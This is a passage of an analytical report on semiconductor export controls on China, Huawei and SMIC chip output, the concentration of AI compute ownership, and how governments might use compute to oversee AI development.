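The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. The exporter tells BIS who the buyer is and what the goods are for, and BIS can approve the sale, add conditions or refuse. BIS can also control chips shipped from other countries, such as those TSMC makes in Taiwan, under the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies US law to a foreign-made chip if the factory used American technology, software or machines to make it and the chip is going to a buyer or country listed in the rule.

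If Huawei sent TSMC a design for an AI chip, TSMC would need a US licence to deliver the chip, because it would make it on machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. If TSMC delivered the chip without one, the US could fine it and stop those companies from selling it machines and parts, which no leading-edge fab can do without. The US applied a version of this rule to Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September.

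The US has mostly relied on agreement with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their exports of chipmaking machines to China. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine there. In early 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to restrict more tools, and the US later exempted both countries from some of its own rules because they had similar ones.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give allies 150 days to adopt American limits. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reports that the bill covers immersion DUV machines, the generation before EUV, and support for machines that China already has. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that the Dutch government calls this unacceptable overreach. On 5 December the bill's supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill.

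China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales, or roughly €9 billion this year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, which would be most of ASML's sales to China. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss of about 10% of ASML's 2028 revenue.

### Four years of controls

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | US requires licences to send China powerful AI chips and tools for advanced fabs |
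| July and September 2023 | Japan, then the Netherlands, require licences for more chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | US closes a gap that let Nvidia sell China slightly weaker chips |
| December 2024 | US restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more tools |
| January 2025 | US announces the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and stricter checks by foundries |
| April 2025 | US requires a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within the limits |
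| May 2025 | US says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | US begins licensing the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | US begins considering sales of the stronger H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | US restricts remote access and formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The limits on AI chips are largely based on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia sold China almost the same chips with slower connections until the 2023 rule removed the condition on connection speed.

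Those rules covered shipments of chips, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Malaysia. BIS (2026) says the November rule will stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions. The rule requires a licence to supply a datacentre that gives companies with headquarters in China more than 12 million points of processing performance. That is only about 760 H100s, or roughly one megawatt of datacentre capacity. The limit also applies to several sites that work as one.

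Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that datacentres already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for companies headquartered in the US. It keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

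### What can Nvidia sell to China now?

Nvidia can apply for licences to sell the H200 to China. The H200 has the same rated speed as an H100 but more memory. Nvidia can't sell its newer Blackwell or Rubin chips there. The US approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and arranged for the chips to pass through the US so it could collect a 25% tariff.

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping any (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She didn't say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter includes no such sales (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

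China had already been keeping out most of Nvidia's H200 chips. Deliveries were still negligible in July, even though the US had licensed more buyers (Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). China let the first ones in around August. Each buyer's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Several internet companies have since received about 10,000 each.

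Reuters reported that about 600,000 more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $25,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses for the older H100, the chips would be worth $15 billion, six times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia has not yet recorded most of those sales or the count is too high. If the count is right, China is refusing chips with about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei will make this year.

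Congress may soon restrict sales further. Its leaders have agreed to add three chip-export bills to the defence bill, one of which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). BIS doesn't currently allow those sales, so the ban would mainly stop the president from permitting them in a trade deal.

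### China's leverage over materials

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and produces nearly all newly refined gallium. Chipmaking machines contain rare-earth magnets, and manufacturers use gallium in power chips and optical links. China has restricted these materials in several steps, often soon after new American rules. It began licensing gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after the US restricted HBM, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US.

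In April 2025 China began requiring licences for seven rare earths. Within weeks, some carmakers ran out of magnets and had to stop production lines. In October China added five more rare earths and copied the American method by claiming control over foreign products that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Buyers who wanted rare earths for advanced chips would have needed case-by-case approval.

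China paused the October rules a month later, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause, but only to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It has also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, but still bans sales to the US military (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). The April licences remain in force (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

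This leverage seems to have worked, at least as a bargaining tool. As part of the 2025 deal, the US lowered tariffs and suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries. Trump agreed to H200 sales soon afterwards, though Nvidia had also lobbied for them for months.

China's restrictions can do damage faster than American restrictions, because a factory without magnets stops within weeks, while an AI developer without new chips can keep using its old ones. But their effect probably won't last as long. Refining rare earths is dirty and unprofitable in most countries, but engineers outside China know how to do it and could build plants within several years, whereas nobody has copied ASML's EUV machine in that time.

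### Making advanced chips without EUV

China's largest foundry, SMIC, prints its most advanced chips with immersion DUV machines, mostly from ASML. For the finest layers, it exposes the wafer several times instead of once, or uses the edges of one set of lines to form a finer set. The extra steps slow production and lower yield.

SMIC's best process in volume production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly half of TSMC's density until 2030. SMIC is also slower, taking about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei Ascend accelerator, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to JPMorgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

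SMIC doesn't publish its yields. For illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work. With the same density of defects, the simple yield formula used earlier gives these results for larger dies:

| Die | Area, mm² | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 | 459 | 70% | 320 |
| Ascend 950, 2026 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Same size as Ascend 910C, 2025 | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |

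This probably explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies when it began to rely more on SMIC. A 400 mm² die has 40% less silicon than one of the older dies, but a wafer gives more than three times as many good dies.

SMIC's wafers are no longer the main limit on Huawei's output. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s this year, which will take about 3,600 wafers a month at 50 good dies per wafer and two dies per chip. Even at a quarter of that yield, Huawei would need less than a quarter of SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity.

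SMIC has other customers for the rest. Huawei's phones use the same family of processes, and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*).

### Memory is the main limit

Huawei can't get enough HBM. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 chip output by adding up how many chips each source of HBM could support. The last column converts these estimates into H100-equivalents.

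| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | old stocks of Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Over 40% of this compute therefore depends on foreign HBM, and only about 14% comes from chips with Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are very uncertain because Epoch AI infers them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

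Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the US restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects these stocks to run out in 2026. Huawei also got around the controls on chips by ordering from TSMC through another company. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that Huawei stockpiled over 2.9 million dies this way.

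Huawei will then need CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume production yet, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its supplier. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high, unless CXMT is already making more than it admits.

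Huawei now expects its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. A better design gets more compute out of each memory stack but doesn't increase the supply of stacks.

### Domestic lithography

China has no lithography machine of its own that can replace ASML's advanced ones in a high-volume fab. In 2025 SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from a Shanghai start-up. Moving from tests like this to volume production can take years, because the machine has to print wafers accurately day after day.

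China's EUV project is at an earlier stage. Journalists reported in December 2025 that engineers, including some who used to work at ASML, had finished a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory earlier that year. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

A single working chip would still be a long way from volume production. ASML took about 13 years to go from its first research machines to volume production. China may be quicker because it knows the approach works and can hire people with experience. But it has to replace Zeiss's mirrors and other specialised parts, so Epoch AI seems right that Chinese advanced lithography is unlikely to matter before 2030.

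Huawei is trying to get around the problem by stacking two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips in 2026 and plans its first stacked Ascend AI chip for 2030. China can still import most of the machines for joining the layers. Large AI dies will be much harder to stack than phone chips, because they contain more defects and give off far more heat.

### China's output compared with Nvidia's

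Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei, and that they will provide 26 times as much compute in total.

| Year and assumption | Huawei, million H100-equivalents | Nvidia, million H100-equivalents | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 | 23 | under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 | nearly 100 | about 1% |
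| 2028, with smuggled HBM ten times the Chinese supply | about 11 | nearly 100 | about 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 | no estimate | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Epoch AI considers smuggling on the scale of the third row implausible, because it would cost more than $40 billion.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI compute. All Chinese designers together would therefore make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, around 5% of Nvidia's output. Broadcom shipped nearly twice that much compute in Google's TPUs in the third quarter alone.

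These figures use chips' rated speeds. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably do less work than their ratings suggest. Huawei is closer to Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which often matters more than processing speed when a model is answering users. On that measure, Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei can also connect thousands of chips into one system, which partly makes up for the weakness of each chip but uses more power.

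### Do the controls work?

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The production figures support the first claim. Without the controls, SMIC could buy EUV machines, Huawei could order from TSMC and Chinese designers could buy HBM from South Korea, so China's output would very likely be several times higher.

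Critics of the controls point out that the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. If China makes so little compute, its developers must either need less of it or get it elsewhere. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the US doesn't allow into China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, says the training may have taken place in datacentres outside China.

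Overseas rental may give Chinese developers far more compute than Huawei does. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion of datacentre revenue next year. A B300 costs about $40,000 and is rated at about 2.4 H100s, so that revenue would buy roughly 2.6–3.7 million H100-equivalents, three or four times Huawei's 2026 output. The comparison is rough, because some of the lost sales would be networking equipment or chips for customers with no link to China, but it suggests that the controls had a very large gap until last month.

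Critics also say the controls have pushed China to invest faster in its own chips. This is surely true to some extent, since Chinese companies that can't buy from TSMC or Nvidia have to help SMIC and Huawei improve. But China set up its first large state chip fund in 2014, eight years before the AI controls. China has also refused most H200s, which weakens Nvidia's argument that American sales would keep it dependent on American technology. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chips.

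The two sides are partly measuring different things. The controls have clearly limited how many advanced chips China makes, but they have done much less to limit the models its developers can train. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and the output of American models, neither of which requires many chips. The lag in models could be small today and still grow if American companies keep adding compute much faster than Chinese ones. The lag is also a poor measure of how many users a Chinese company can serve or how many experiments it can run.

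The November rule, which requires datacentres with Chinese customers to have licences by mid-February 2027, should help show how much Chinese developers depend on foreign compute. If their models fall further behind over the following year or two, foreign compute was probably keeping them close. If they don't, either compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe, or Chinese developers have found another way to get it. Records of where they trained their models would help distinguish between these explanations, but companies have little reason to publish them.

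Huawei's output after its stocks of HBM run out will show how well the controls on memory and tools work. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei would make hardly more compute in 2028 than in 2026 if it used only Chinese HBM. If it makes several million chips with Chinese HBM in 2028, those controls will have delayed China by only a few years. Teardowns of the chips could instead find mostly smuggled HBM, which would mean that the problem is enforcement.

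Rents are another clue, since the same chip should cost more to rent in China than elsewhere if compute is scarcer there. But China's own import restrictions would push rents up too, so high rents alone wouldn't show that the American controls were responsible.

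## Who ends up with the compute, and what follows for frontier AI?

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own almost none of the compute they use. Suppliers further up the chain are much more concentrated than the owners. This makes it easier for governments to oversee AI through its chips, but also easier for a few companies and governments to abuse their control over the supply.

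### Who owns the chips?

These are Epoch AI's estimates of the chips sold by the end of 2025, with shares calculated from its total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Owner | Million H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 13% |
| Meta | about 2.3 | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% |
| All Chinese companies | just over 1 | just over 5% |
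| Everyone else | about 4.7 | about 24% |

Google owns the most AI compute because of its TPUs, which make up roughly four-fifths of its total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Epoch AI divides the chips each designer has sold among their buyers. It assigns all the TPUs to Google and all the Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia discloses only that its largest customers account for about half of its datacentre revenue. Epoch AI combines that with analysts' estimates and gives Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's datacentre sales in 2025, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%. It then compares the implied spending with each company's capex. It raised Meta's share from the analysts' estimate of about 11% because the lower figure would have meant that Nvidia's share of Meta's capex fell during an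 AI boom.

The series ends in December 2025, and the hyperscalers' share may have stopped rising since. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of datacentre products to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to everyone else, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to everyone else grew 195% in a year, which implies that sales to hyperscalers grew only about 70%. But Google and Amazon are also installing more of their own chips, so the effect on the hyperscalers' overall share is unclear.

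The US has 55% of the world's hyperscale datacentre capacity, up from 52% three years earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's December 2025 figures in CIO Dive. These figures count capacity by location and include ordinary cloud computing. American companies also own many of the sites in other countries, so the American-owned share is higher than 55%.

### Who uses them?

An owner pays for the chips, bears the depreciation and decides who can use them. A renter gets the same computing power without buying the chips, but loses it when the contract ends. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using in December 2025, wherever it came from. The last column is based on an assumed worldwide total of 16 million H100-equivalents running.

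| Developer | Million H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The five together used about 38%. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other companies' cloud services. The range for Google DeepMind is wide because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips. About half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with products such as search and advertising.

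Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows how heavily a developer can rely on renting. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that the company also plans datacentres of its own.

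A developer that rents compute can still be locked into paying for it. Anthropic has to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though payment is due only as the capacity is delivered, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Other totals for Anthropic's commitments run to almost $800 billion because they include chip leases and spending that Anthropic only expects. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. So far, Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its compute costs. Compute cost twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 55% of it a year later, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

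### How do buyers get scarce chips?

Companies need money to get compute, but money is often not enough. In September 2024 Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told investors that he and Elon Musk had begged Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for more GPUs over dinner. Huang had said earlier that year that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in supplying a datacentre that wasn't ready. This policy favours companies that already have land and power.

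Nvidia also has a reason to distribute its chips among more buyers, since Google and Amazon are both customers and competitors. The first cloud providers to receive its Vera Rubin systems included CoreWeave and Nebius, two much smaller companies in which Nvidia has invested.

Buyers at every stage secure their place in the queue with long contracts and advance payments. In one quarter, Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three times its quarterly revenue. A new chip designer can't make commitments close to that size to TSMC and the memory makers.

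Suppliers also increasingly help finance their customers' compute. In August Nvidia agreed to provide more than $100 billion of credit support for an OpenAI datacentre in Ohio that will use only Nvidia chips, according to *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent, with the interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. At 9% a year, each dollar of rent would become $1.54 of debt after five years.

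Companies can also avoid waiting for Nvidia's chips by designing their own or buying someone else's. Parekh reported that OpenAI plans to buy Google's TPUs and that Oracle will rent them out from 2027. Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. But TPUs, Trainium and OpenAI's chip all need the same TSMC wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's chips. When those are short, another chip designer changes who gets the compute but adds very little to the total.

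Small buyers have the fewest options. By May 2026, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% during the year, and Epoch AI thought the most likely cause was buying by OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Nvidia's share and margin

Nvidia supplies roughly two-thirds of new AI compute. Epoch AI expects it to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, an average of about 5.8 million a quarter. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter. If we guess that Amazon, AMD, Huawei and others together made another million, Nvidia's share was 66% and Google's 23%. Nvidia's 69% share of high-bandwidth memory in 2025 suggests a similar figure.

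Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October. After research and other operating expenses, it kept $77.5 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue, or 67%, as operating profit. It expects a gross margin of 71–72% next quarter, which is still above TSMC's.

At a 75% margin, a chip that sells for $40,000 costs about $10,000 to make. A supplier with a 50% margin could sell the same chip for $20,000. The savings would pay for many engineers, which is why so many of Nvidia's largest customers now have their own chip design teams. Nvidia has kept its margin partly because customers' software already runs on its chips, and partly because its rivals can't get enough wafers and memory to replace Nvidia.

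### Where is concentration greatest?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four companies with equal shares score 2,500, and a hundred with equal shares score 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

| Stage | Shares used, % | Index |
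|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML 100 | 10,000 |
| Foundry revenue, all nodes, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5, Samsung 5.9, SMIC 5.4, others smaller | about 5,400 |
| AI chip design, by new compute, third quarter of 2026 | Nvidia 66, Google 23, others 11 | about 4,900 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 40, Samsung 40, Micron 20 (assumed) | 3,600 |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | Google 25, Microsoft 17, Amazon 13, Meta 11, Oracle 5, others smaller | about 1,300 |

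Lithography is by far the most concentrated stage, and ownership is the least concentrated. The order of the stages in between is less certain. If the smaller chip designers made 2 million H100-equivalents instead of 1 million, the index for chip design would fall to about 4,000. The memory shares are round numbers based on Samsung's recent catch-up with SK Hynix, but the index for memory can't be below 3,333 when three companies share the market.

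The definition of the market matters even more. For AI accelerators alone, TSMC's share is probably at least 95%, which would put the foundry index above 9,000. The index for all nodes is also rising. The research firm Counterpoint put TSMC at 75% of the market in the third quarter (Voltgrid News, *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3*, 2026), and that share alone contributes 5,600 points.

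An index of 1,300 indicates fairly competitive ownership, but it doesn't account for the owners' shared dependence on a few suppliers or the stakes some of them hold in their customers. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue. Among the five frontier developers alone, the index for compute use was about 2,200.

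### Will two developers take most of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the supply of chips. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, while OpenAI's has grown threefold a year. In Epoch AI's simple illustration of where this could lead, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

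Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable AI compute sooner, by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects the industry to add 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028, with the two companies taking half of the new capacity by the end of 2027. But taking half of the additions can't bring their share of the total above half, so they would need well over half of the 2028 additions, in a year when Google, Meta and SpaceX will also want chips.

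Some of the capacity has backing. CRN reported that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to provide more than 20 GW for the two developers by the end of 2028, and that they closed the first $35 billion of financing, for 1 GW, in June. The 20 GW would be about 13% of Patel's additions for the three years, or 27% of the 75 GW in the middle case used earlier for spending. On this evidence, a majority by 2028 looks unlikely, though a third is quite possible.

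The leading developers, whoever they are, will eventually have little of other people's compute left to take over, and their growth will then depend on how fast the whole industry can build. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold growth would then mean more than doubling the world's AI capex every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, the largest developers' compute will grow more slowly by around the end of the decade.

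### Can governments use compute to oversee AI?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can use compute to govern AI. Chips are physical objects, so they are harder to copy and hide than data or algorithms. The paper describes compute as a good place to intervene because it is detectable, excludable (people can be kept from using it), quantifiable, and produced by a concentrated supply chain. Governments that intervene there could see who is building the largest models, direct compute towards useful research, and enforce limits on dangerous training.

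How well this works depends on how much hardware a worrying training run needs. California's 2025 frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The next table shows how long different sets of chips would take to perform that many operations, assuming they run at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Everything OpenAI used at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 20 hours |
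| 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 15 days |
| A datacentre drawing about 22 MW | 16,000 | 3 months |
| The largest site allowed without a licence under November's US rule on Chinese customers | 760 | 5 years |

Satellite images can reveal the largest developers' gigawatt sites, but they can't identify a single training run at the legal threshold. A 22 MW datacentre looks like hundreds of others, and a developer could split the work between several smaller ones. Google trained its first Gemini models across more than one datacentre in 2023. Splitting a run slows it down, since the sites have to keep exchanging results, but better methods keep reducing the delay. Inspectors would therefore need sales records and reports from cloud companies as well as satellite images.

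Compute is **excludable** because people can be denied access to it. Export controls have kept most advanced chips out of China, but not enough to prevent a large training run. Grunewald and Fist, cited by Epoch AI, estimate that smugglers brought in over 100,000 A100s and H100s in 2024. Even if many were the slower A100s, that is enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run within weeks. Rented chips are easier to withhold, because the owner can cut off a customer at any time. Withholding chips doesn't help once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), because running a model takes far less compute than training it.

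Compute is **quantifiable**, since whoever makes or owns chips can easily count them. Outsiders' estimates are much less precise (the range for DeepMind is 1.0–2.5 million), so regulators would have to require disclosure. Deciding what to count is harder. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users, and most of its research compute in 2024 went on experiments, not final training runs. A rule based only on the size of a single training run misses most of that compute.

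The premise that compute supply is **concentrated** has become stronger since 2024 at TSMC and has not changed at ASML. Chip design has become slightly less concentrated, now that Google sells TPUs and OpenAI has its own chip. China's separate supply chain is the main exception, though it still produces only about 5% as much compute as Nvidia.

More efficient algorithms weaken oversight of compute over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 16,000 H100s to train today would take 2,000 in two years. Supporters of oversight reply that the largest developers benefit from the same improvements and will reach any new capability first. If so, oversight gives society a year or two to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap.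 That delay could be very valuable, even though it is temporary.

Compute is therefore most useful for overseeing the few developers with more than about a million H100-equivalents, and much less useful for catching a small group that is trying to hide.

### Who oversees those in control?

The concentration of compute makes oversight practical, but it also makes abuse easier. A government that can stop a dangerous training run can also stop a foreign competitor or a domestic company it dislikes. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US never enforced, would have let the US government set limits on AI chips for most countries.

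Cloud companies have similar power over their customers. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after new European sanctions. It restored service within days, after Nayara went to court. The case involved email and office software, but a company can withdraw AI compute in the same way. AI developers are in a particularly awkward position because they often rent compute from a competitor. Anthropic rents from Google, and it has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 datacentre and part of Colossus 2.

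Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest leaving small-scale computing alone, protecting customers' privacy and reviewing the rules regularly. These limits are sensible, but they offer less protection when a government doesn't accept them. A country without fabs, toolmakers or large clouds has little influence over other governments, whether or not they accept the limits.

### Public compute and competition law

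The European Union plans to respond by building more of its own compute. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said in November that Europe plans seven AI gigafactories for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter was higher than that.

If each of the seven sites has the 100,000 chips originally planned, they would have 700,000 in total. If those are Nvidia B300s, they would equal about 1.7 million H100s, almost exactly what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The funding may not cover that many chips. Seven 0.2 GW sites would cost $50–70 billion at $36–50 billion per gigawatt, so the plan needs either more private investment or fewer chips.

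The gigafactories would also run on imported accelerators, so they wouldn't protect Europe from a US decision to stop selling it new chips. ASML gives Europe more leverage over that decision than any datacentre could. The gigafactories would still give European companies and researchers capacity under European law that no American cloud company could switch off, which would help in a dispute.

National research computers are far smaller. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, which provide about 0.3% of OpenAI's compute that year. It would need nine months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But universities don't need to train frontier models to study them, and testing a model for dangerous abilities takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. A few thousand chips can therefore support a lot of independent research, though they won't change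 who leads in frontier AI.

Competition law could deal with some of the behaviour described here. Authorities can block mergers, forbid a dominant company from punishing customers who buy rival chips, and examine deals in which a supplier invests in its own customers. Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, is an obvious case to examine, because developers use the site to publish models for every kind of chip.

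Competition law is much less useful at the most concentrated stages. ASML and TSMC reached their positions mainly by succeeding where others gave up, and having a monopoly isn't illegal in itself in the US or the EU. A court could order ASML to license its patents, but a licensee would still need Zeiss's mirrors and many years of practice. Splitting TSMC into two companies would leave both dependent on fabs in Taiwan. Regulators can do more about the links between chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers, where customers already have alternatives that restrictive contracts could take away.
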